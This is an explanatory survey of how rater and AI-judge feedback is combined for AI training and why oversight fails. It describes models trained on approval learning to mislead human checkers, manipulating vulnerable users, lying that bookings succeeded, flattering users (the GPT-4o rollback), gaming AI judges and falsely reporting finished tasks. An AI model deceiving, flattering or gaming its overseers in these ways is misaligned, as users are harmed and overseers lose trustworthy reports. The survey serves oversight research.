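When raters give scores instead of choosing between two answers, one person can move the mean as far as the scale allows. Suppose four raters score an answer 60, 62, 65 and 70 out of 100, and a fifth gives it 0. The mean drops from 64.3 to 51.4. The median, or middle score, is 62. A trimmed mean discards the same number of scores from each end and averages the rest. Here, dropping 0 and 70 gives 62.3.

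If fewer than half the scores are arbitrary, the median lies within the range of the honest ones, however extreme the arbitrary scores are. A trimmed mean has the same property if it drops at least as many scores from each end as there are arbitrary scores. This is because any arbitrary score that remains after trimming has at least one honest score above it and another below it.

The guarantee is weaker when the honest raters disagree. If four honest raters give 20, 20, 80 and 80, a fifth can place the median anywhere between 20 and 80. Neither rule corrects a bias shared by the honest raters. The rules also don't improve on a majority vote when raters only choose A or B, because the median of those votes is the majority choice.

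### Estimating each rater's reliability

A developer who knew how accurate each rater was could do better than a simple majority vote. If errors are independent and p is the chance that a rater is right, that rater's vote should have a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, which is more than the combined weight of five raters who are right 60% of the time, at 0.41 each. A rater who clicks at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts toward the opposite answer.

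Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate such error rates without knowing the right answers, using patient records as their example. A typical version of the procedure starts by treating the majority label on each item as provisionally correct. It then tabulates how often each rater gives each label for each provisional answer. It uses these tables to weight the raters' labels in a new estimate of the right answers, recomputes the tables, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Using a full table instead of a single accuracy figure also captures habits such as calling too many comparisons a tie.

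The procedure can mistake a correct minority for bad raters. Suppose five raters label 100 comparisons. Two experts are always right, while the other three share a misconception and get the same 30 comparisons wrong. The majority label is wrong on those 30, so when raters are scored against it, the three mistaken raters look 100% accurate and the experts look 70% accurate. The next round gives the mistaken raters even more weight. A plain majority vote would have got the same 30 comparisons wrong, but this procedure also produces misleading accuracy scores that could lead the developer to remove the experts.

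The mathematics does not protect against errors that raters share, because it assumes that raters err independently once the right answer is fixed. Kohli's AI judges did not err independently, and on one dataset the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. At best, the method closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have reached. Weighting judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers helped even less.

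*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene approach to preference training. The method estimates the right label for each comparison (A, B or tie) and a reliability score for each rater. It discards estimated ties and gives the remaining comparisons more weight when reliable raters agree about them. The adjustment is mild, since a comparison on which reliable raters split evenly still gets half the maximum weight.

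Huang and colleagues tested this on two datasets with two language models and three training methods, using automated benchmarks that compare a model's answers with those of older GPT-4 models. Of 36 results, 32 improved, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin, and none fell by more than 1.1 percentage points. With DPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came where ordinary training had gone badly wrong. In one such case, ordinary training cut a model's win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, while with the new method it still fell to 25.6%.

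It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from knowing who is reliable. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, the method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an unweighted vote, so it trained on fewer and clearer examples. Removing the comparisons that raters had marked as least confident achieved about half of the full gain, raising the Arena-Hard win rate to 45.2%. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in, and "rater 3" may be many different people. The gains there may reflect better handling of disagreement, but they aren't evidence that the method found bad raters.

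Individual scores should be treated with caution even when the rater identities are real. Most MultiPref raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and Huang and colleagues traced scores below 0.4 mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons. A company that dismissed its lowest scorers would therefore mostly dismiss people it had little data on.

All these estimates also assume that a correct label exists. Huang and colleagues call the inferred preference a statistical summary and do not claim that it is objectively correct, but their method still lowers the score of any rater who consistently disagrees with it. Weighting raters differently cannot recover a preference they never had, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether labels reflect a real preference before deciding how to combine them.

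### Adding a few trusted ratings

In the example with two experts, the labels alone can't show who is right, because the same labels would result if the three others were right. So someone has to check some of the answers. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) showed in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a limited amount of checking can be enough even when most raters are hostile.

In their setting, raters score items between 0 and 1, and the manager wants to pick out the best fraction β of the items. A fraction g of raters is reliable, but nobody knows which ones. The others may answer arbitrarily and may collude, knowing exactly how the reliable raters behave. The manager also rates a random sample of items. These trusted ratings are necessary when g is below one half, because hostile raters could otherwise imitate the reliable group perfectly, with the items shuffled, and the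 manager could not tell from the scores which group was reliable.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Reliable raters make independent errors.
- If the manager considers one item substantially better than another, each reliable rater's scores must on average agree. Their actual numbers may differ, so harsh and lenient raters both qualify.
- Raters receive items at random.
- The manager's ratings may be noisy but must be right on average.

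With equal numbers of raters and items, each rater must score on the order of 1/(βg³ε⁴) items, and the manager on the order of log(1/(gβε))/(βε²). The average quality of the selected items is then within ε of the best possible, with 99% probability. Neither workload grows with the size of the dataset.

The proof depends on reliable raters giving similar ratings. They form one large cluster, and there can be at most 1/g separate clusters of that size. The manager's ratings show which cluster to trust. Because two raters rarely score the same items, the algorithm must first fill in each rater's missing scores, using a constraint that favours a small number of distinct patterns of opinion.

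The workloads can be very large. The theorem does not specify constant factors, so the figures here leave them out. If half the raters are reliable, the manager wants the better half of the items and ε is 0.2, the formulas give 10,000 scores per rater and about 150 for the manager. If a quarter are reliable, the manager wants the top tenth and ε is 0.1, the figures rise to 6.4 million per rater and about 6,000 for the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number for raters could probably be reduced, while the manager's is close to the minimum.

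Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, worked out how small the reliable fraction can be for yes-or-no questions. If each rater judges m random items and reliable raters are right with probability p, a constant number of trusted answers is enough to recover nearly all the others whenever

g > 1/(2p)^m

At or below this threshold, hostile raters can make the data worthless. When each rater judges one item (m = 1), the threshold is the majority-vote limit derived above, stated as the share of reliable raters instead of arbitrary ones. Judging more items lowers the threshold because a rater's answers form a pattern. If reliable raters never err and everyone judges ten items, slightly more than one reliable rater in 1,024 is enough. However, the number of raters must grow roughly as the number of items to the power m. For 1,000 items and only two judgements per rater, that means around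 a million people.

With trusted ratings, a manager can identify a correct minority by keeping the group of raters that matches the trusted answers, even if it is small. This doesn't help if the manager shares the majority's misconception, and on questions of values it only ensures that the manager's view prevails. For most projects, a small trusted set may be more useful for checking a voting rule than for running these algorithms. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples to choose between a plain majority vote and more elaborate rules, and on eight new datasets their selector chose the plain majority every time.

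### Raters with something to gain

Some raters judge well but misreport their preferences to influence the finished model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, one who cares only about a first quality and one who cares only about a second. Option A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while option B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total satisfaction of 1, against 0.75 for B. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second quality, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The lie raises the first rater's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the second rater's from 0.5 to 0.

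Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one strategic rater can, in the worst case, push the result from nearly the best possible to nearly worthless under an existing method that maximises average satisfaction. In their construction, the rater exaggerates a preference about a quality that nobody actually cares about.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. With k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with no more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter may want what everyone else hates, and both options may be nearly worthless. These cases are deliberately extreme, so the result does not mean that a typical project with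 ten raters would lose 90% of the achievable satisfaction.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality and takes the median for each quality separately. To allow for uncertainty in the estimates, it chooses the model with the best worst-case score. A rater's possible gain from lying then shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons they label. But the bound on lost satisfaction includes a term proportional to the number of raters, so keeping that term constant with ten times as many raters would take a hundred times as many labels from each.

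The guarantee requires a rater's satisfaction to be a weighted sum of known qualities, and the model to be able to achieve any combination of those qualities within fixed ranges. If two of the qualities are brevity and completeness, the model must be able to maximise both at once. This removes the trade-off that made lying worthwhile in the two-rater example. Whether to have more or less of each quality becomes a separate question, so raters have no reason to lie about one quality to influence another.

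A median also ignores how strongly people feel. If five of nine raters slightly prefer more flattery and four strongly object, the median favours flattery, although less of it would raise average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound suggests that this kind of loss shrinks as more raters join, which can happen only if the median and average opinions coincide in the population the raters come from.

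## Why training pressure finds the weakest overseer

Each round of training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that overseers approved, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones that overseers miss. The miss rate that a developer measures on ordinary answers before training can therefore be far too low for the answers the model gives afterwards. Majority votes, medians and reliability weights don't account for this change, because they treat the answers under review as fixed.

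### Selection among errors

Suppose 60% of a model's answers to some kind of question are correct, 36% contain an obvious error and 4% contain a subtle one. Overseers approve 90% of the correct answers. They catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones, so they miss 17% of all errors. After each round, the developer discards the rejected answers and trains the model to produce the three kinds in the same proportions as among the approved answers. The new share of each kind is its old share times its approval rate, divided by the total share approved.

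| Rounds of training | Correct | Obvious error | Subtle error | Miss rate on all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 36.0% | 4.0% | 17% |
| 1 | 88.8% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 43% |
| 2 | 94.3% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 71% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 79% |

The model now gets under 5% of its answers wrong, down from 40%. But overseers now miss 79% of the remaining errors, although none of them has become less careful.

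Correct answers win in the long run here only because overseers approve them slightly more often than subtle errors. Suppose overseers approve 70% of correct answers, perhaps because the honest answer is often an unsatisfying "it depends", but still approve 80% of subtle errors. The ratio of subtle errors to correct answers then grows by a factor of 0.8/0.7 each round, and subtle errors outnumber correct answers after 21 rounds. The averages at the start don't reveal this, because overseers approve 70% of correct answers and only 17% of wrong answers overall.

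Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a common training method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. They show that it behaves like natural selection. If the chance of a mistaken verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, the direction of training depends on one number:

J = 1 − false alarm rate − miss rate

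Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative, and at zero the model drifts. In the second version of the example, J is 0.53 for all errors together but −0.1 for subtle ones. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates can change during training, in which case J gives only the direction at that moment. A developer who wants to know where training will end up therefore needs J for the worst kind of error the model can produce. Kinds of answer that the model never gives can be left out, because they cannot grow in these equations.

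A reward model fitted to overseers' verdicts also reproduces their mistakes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines this for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise the result, the language model becomes more sycophantic if, among the answers it already produces, the reward model tends to score the agreeable ones higher. To a first approximation, the gap between the average scores of agreeable and other answers determines whether sycophancy increases.

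### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

Several experiments suggest that training can tolerate very unreliable feedback. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of training with automatic checkers, which mark a model's answers right or wrong. One of those studies reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about programming, based on experiments that randomly reversed the results of software tests.

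Rad and colleagues' formula predicts this, since J is still 0.2 when 40% of rewards are reversed at random, so training should only slow down. But the tolerance is less dependable than the headline figures suggest. According to Gupta and Joshi, a Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, when J was still 0.4. They also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. One Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 percentage points on the same test after training on entirely random rewards, and researchers still dispute why. Good results after bad feedback may therefore be due more to these particular models than to the feedback.

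The larger problem is that random reversals give a model no pattern to learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random with consistent errors on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding one fault at a time to a perfect checker. Moderate random noise delayed training but hardly changed the final result. A fault that rejected correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

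Faults that made the checker accept wrong answers did far more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the checker approved anything containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write Python-like code and invent its output instead of doing the working that had led to correct answers. Egashira and colleagues found that a collapse like this can happen even when the checker wrongly approves very few answers at the start.

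The damage depended on how often the model used the word before training and how much the word raised its reward. A keyword that worked only half the time did no such damage because it raised the reward too little. Some consistent errors are harmless for a similar reason. Gupta and Joshi describe incomplete software tests that approved some wrong programs and inflated training scores, yet left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, apparently because the model had no way to target the gaps in the tests.

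*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* states that its controlled noise does not represent persistent blind spots, so the two sets of results are compatible. Human raters who reward web links without opening them, as Anthropic's crowd workers did, are closer to the checker that approves anything containing the word "python".

### People with three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of this selection on people. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to check answers the models gave before and after this training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers ten. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts,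 and nobody knew which version of a model had produced an answer.

Wen and colleagues trained two reward models for the questions, one on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest available tests. The miss rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

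| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Checkers who made more mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, that share rose, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

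The last column matters most for the weakest overseer. It shows that most checkers got worse, so replacing a few gullible ones would not have solved the problem. The checkers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so people relied on running tests, and the programs often passed every test a checker wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, the later one passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier one 58.3%, but only the later one got past the checker.

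The programming result is somewhat less surprising than it looks, because Wen and colleagues built the checkers' weakness into the reward. They chose the two simplest tests because people in a pilot study had checked programs with about two simple tests each. The reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched one another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), so it was a fair imitation. The Chatbot Arena result doesn't have this problem, because its votes came from ordinary users judging ordinary conversations.

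Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it was little better than guessing.

### When a model can tell overseers apart

A model trained on paid raters' feedback usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so training can reward it only for exploiting weaknesses common enough to raise approval across the whole pool. Ordinary users lack this protection, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens without it.

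Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a small minority rewarded encouragement. Each conversation began with background about the user, which suggested that users in the minority were gullible or dependent.

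A model that had to treat all users alike would not learn to encourage everyone, because that would please 2% of users and displease the rest. But a model that can recognise the 2% loses nothing by encouraging only them. The Llama model learned to do this, and it still gave appropriate advice to everyone else. The result held even when the background did not describe the minority as gullible, because other differences between the users were enough. In the earlier example of ten reviewers, every bad item would reach the weakest reviewer only through bad luck or an attacker, whereas here ordinary training was enough to direct the bad advice to the users it would please.

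The problem did not show up in average scores. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on such tests.

Filtering the training data with another AI model worked better in some settings and backfired in one. A booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When the filter removed conversations containing such lies, the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less able to recognise. In terms of the worked example, the developers had raised the catch rate for one kind of error, and training then shifted the model towards another kind with a lower catch rate.

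Williams and colleagues tested all of this only on simulated users, and they concede that one of their other settings was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters. They expect the protection for paid raters to weaken when raters chat with the model before judging it, as Anthropic's crowd workers did, because a conversation reveals something about the rater.

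### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

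Before the launch, the company's automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers did not specifically report sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

These impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update, and it went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

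User ratings were part of the reward during training and also among the measures in the trial meant to check the result. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will do well in a trial that counts user ratings, whether or not it has improved. The experts' impressions were vaguer, but they did not have this flaw.

The episode is weaker evidence about the mechanism than a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the ratings. But its response fits the diagnosis. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

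### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Two studies from 2026 follow the process more closely by replacing the human overseer with an AI judge, whose miss rate can be measured throughout training, though people may not fail in the same way. Both use GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with known answers, and in both the judge sees the model's answer but not the correct one.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judge its own answers and then trained it to prefer those it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The training also fooled judges from other companies that had played no part in it. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of the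 wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Training against the whole panel made things worse and also fooled a larger judge outside it.

Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning before it answered. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so an accurate model has less room to mislead. When Zhou allowed reasoning and the model started out 84% accurate, the gap was only 9 percentage points. The effect is also not inevitable, since it appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model.

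The most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's. This cut its miss rate to 1.2%, whereas just telling it to recompute the answer left the rate at 71.9%. A judge that works independently and accepts only a matching answer misses an error only when it makes the same mistake as the model, so its miss rate can't exceed its own error rate. But the judge, whether a model or a human, has to be able to solve the problem. On programming tasks, answering first helped the larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

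Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks whether the speed and extent of the failure depend on the judge's own ability or on the gap between judge and model. Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges in 12 combinations. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers. The table shows the results for five of the judges overseeing the smaller model, which was initially 33% accurate.

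| Judge | Miss rate at the start | Miss rate in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 2% |

Three of these judges began with nearly the same miss rate and ended between 76% and 89%, so the initial rate was a poor predictor of the final one. Even the best judge's miss rate almost tripled. The small model's accuracy stayed flat under the best judge, but that judge was not the cause, because rewarding the model for truly correct answers didn't detectably improve it either. The large falls in accuracy under the weakest judges can be attributed to those judges, because no such falls occurred with correct rewards.

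Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less deeply. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between this initial ability and the eventual extent of the failure was −0.69. Larger judges did better within a model family, but size was a poor guide across families.

The evidence on speed is weaker. A 3-billion-parameter judge overseeing the smaller model had a bigger size advantage than a 7-billion-parameter judge overseeing the larger one. If the size gap determined how quickly judges were fooled, the first judge should have lasted at least as long, but it passed Wang's main threshold for being fooled 3.5 times sooner. A second planned comparison favored the same explanation, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it oversaw, and it was about as good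 at the problems as that model. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when the model is much more capable than its judge, the case that matters most for human oversight of advanced AI.

### Research that reviewers cannot check

Bowkis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents' research on how to make the next generation of AI safe, which, unlike school mathematics, has no answer key. Under the plan they examine, agents do more and more of this research, and people use the results to estimate how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

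Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about honesty in real use. Agents trained on human approval will make mistakes on such tasks, and the mistakes that survive training will be those that reviewers tend to overlook. Reviewers who check the finished research have the same blind spots as the people whose approval was used to train the agents.

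Bowkis and colleagues give more reasons to expect problems. Agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and reviewers would not think to look for them. Agents may also produce more work than anyone can read carefully, or rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Because copies of one model share the same training, if they write ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe, all ten may rest on the same mistaken assumption.

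Human researchers also share errors, and science has often corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues answer that correction depends on being able to try things and fail safely, as physicists could when experiments failed to find the aether. With a powerful AI system, people might discover only after its release that they were wrong to judge it safe.

This argument is about what could happen, and nobody has yet measured whether AI safety research by agents contains more hidden errors than comparable human work. The experiments on people and AI judges support its central step, that training on approval makes the remaining errors harder to catch, but they don't show how strong the effect would be for agents trained mostly on tasks with checkable answers. Bowkis and colleagues cite signs of trouble in current models, such as GPT-5.5 falsely reporting that it had finished impossible programming tasks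 29% of the time, but they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. To measure errors that are harder to catch, they propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help.

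## How human judges of AI debates go wrong

Debate is meant to expose the errors that training on human approval leaves behind. It encourages honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie, according to the summary of the original 2018 proposal in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). This condition depends on the judge as much as on the debaters, because a refutation only works if the judge recognises it. The condition could hold for most judges and questions but fail for some, and average accuracy would not reveal that.

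### Early experiments and the hidden story

The first tests with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked 194 crowd workers to choose between two answers to a question about a long story, which they could look at for only 90 seconds. The workers sometimes saw only the story, sometimes also short extracts supporting each answer, and sometimes the extracts plus a written argument for each side. They did best with the extracts but no arguments, possibly because the two arguments were independent, so neither rebutted the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, but people did about equally well with and without the arguments.

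Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge altogether. Two human debaters could read it and quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a lone expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and also kept the story hidden. Its human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

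Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge, a setup that favours debate. The judge lacks only the text, and the debaters can supply the relevant parts in quotations that the judge knows are real. Someone judging a dispute about a mathematical proof may be unable to follow the proof, and quotations would not fix that. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that having more information is only one way a model may be stronger than its overseers.

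The choice of questions also helped. Both teams used questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. This gave them reliable answers to score against, but it excluded questions that even well-informed people get wrong, which are the ones that matter when a guarantee has to allow for a fraction ε of questions on which all overseers fail.

Judges still made mistakes under these favourable conditions. Michael and colleagues found that in 33% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. A minimum number of rounds would prevent some of these mistakes. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. Better debaters might avoid such oversights. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate did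 no better than consultancy.

Khan and colleagues' results suggest that better debaters help judges. AI judges became more accurate as AI debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. However, the researchers mostly increased persuasiveness by generating up to 16 arguments and picking the one that another model rated most convincing. Debaters trained at length against a judge could find weaknesses in the judge that this limited search would miss.

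### Rhetoric that changes verdicts

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University tested whether rhetoric could give a debater an unfair advantage. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side presented facts, made its case, then rebutted the other side. The judge read only the debate.

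For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 in which they had an AI model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring:** the debater kept returning to the facts from its opening and used them to frame the rest of the case.
- **Verbosity:** the debater used more words than necessary and added another supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relied on flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
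- **Jargon:** the debater used legal, forensic or professional-sounding terms.

The rewritten side was the truthful one in half of these debates, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. In all, there were 68 debates and 369 judges, each of whom judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used one of the four techniques, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. Half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the estimated shift towards the side using the technique. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant, since only about 75 people judged debates with each technique. The study is good evidence that the techniques sway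 judges on average, but it doesn't show which of them do.

The 8.6 points come from debates selected for rhetoric that had already worked on an AI judge. The researchers first showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one switched its verdict towards the rewritten side and none switched away. They regenerated debates that failed. Unscreened rhetoric in ordinary debates would probably have less effect. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked, and would have far more attempts, so the figure isn't an upper limit on what training could produce.

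Another feature of the design probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments but left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never got to object that the jargon was empty or the choice a false one. Debate relies on such objections. A fairer test would let the opponent respond to the rewritten speech.

### Some questions defeat most judges

The judges in Liu and colleagues' study were right only about 52% of the time overall, and about as often in the plain debates. The techniques didn't lower the average because the right and wrong sides had equal numbers of rewritten speeches. If only the wrong side had used them, a shift of 8.6 points would have lowered accuracy to about 43%. Training debaters on those verdicts would reward the wrong side more often than the right one.

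Accuracy also varied widely between stories. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, it was 72% on *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, 66% on *The Diamond Necklace*, 51% on *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* and 29% on *The Missing Briefcase*. Most people who read a debate about the briefcase blamed an innocent person. A separate 507-person study compares juries with single judges, but juries would not necessarily help in a case like this. If three independent judges are each right 29% of the time, their majority is right only 20% of the time. Formal debate protocols that tolerate judge errors need a limit on how common questions that most judges get wrong can be, and four stories are far too few to estimate that limit.

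The order of speakers may explain part of the difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues interpret as an advantage for the first speaker. But the truthful side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could come from the stories, the order or both. Running each debate in both orders would separate the two effects. If order does matter, showing each order to half the judges would keep it from favouring one side.

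Judges' explanations show that a single misleading detail can decide a case. In the necklace story, judges who relied on physical evidence, such as heel marks in the carpet, were right 85% of the time. The others were right 25% of the time, and many of them focused on another suspect's large pockets, which could have hidden the necklace. Yet in the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence were right less often than the others (63% against 76%). Telling judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help in some debates and hurt in others.

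Judges who noticed the rhetoric were no more likely than other judges to identify the culprit (52% against 51%). About 30% correctly identified which side had used a technique, and they chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%). But that side was as likely to be right as wrong, so choosing it less often would not be expected to improve accuracy. For example, a judge who penalises jargon will sometimes penalise a truthful expert.

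It would also be hard to pick out good judges by asking about their confidence, experience or familiarity with the subject. Judges who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time. Experience with debates did not improve accuracy, and people who said they knew detective stories well did somewhat worse than those who did not.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The detective stories gave judges no reason to prefer one suspect in advance. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges rated factual claims as true or false, heard from one or two AI advisers over three rounds, and then rated the claims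 again. The advisers could cite both reliable and unreliable websites.

| Judges and format | Right before | Right after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics by almost exactly the same amount. The paper's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. The 4.7-point gap for sceptics could be due to chance. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.2 and a figure caption gives one below 0.01, but the number of sessions supports 0.2.

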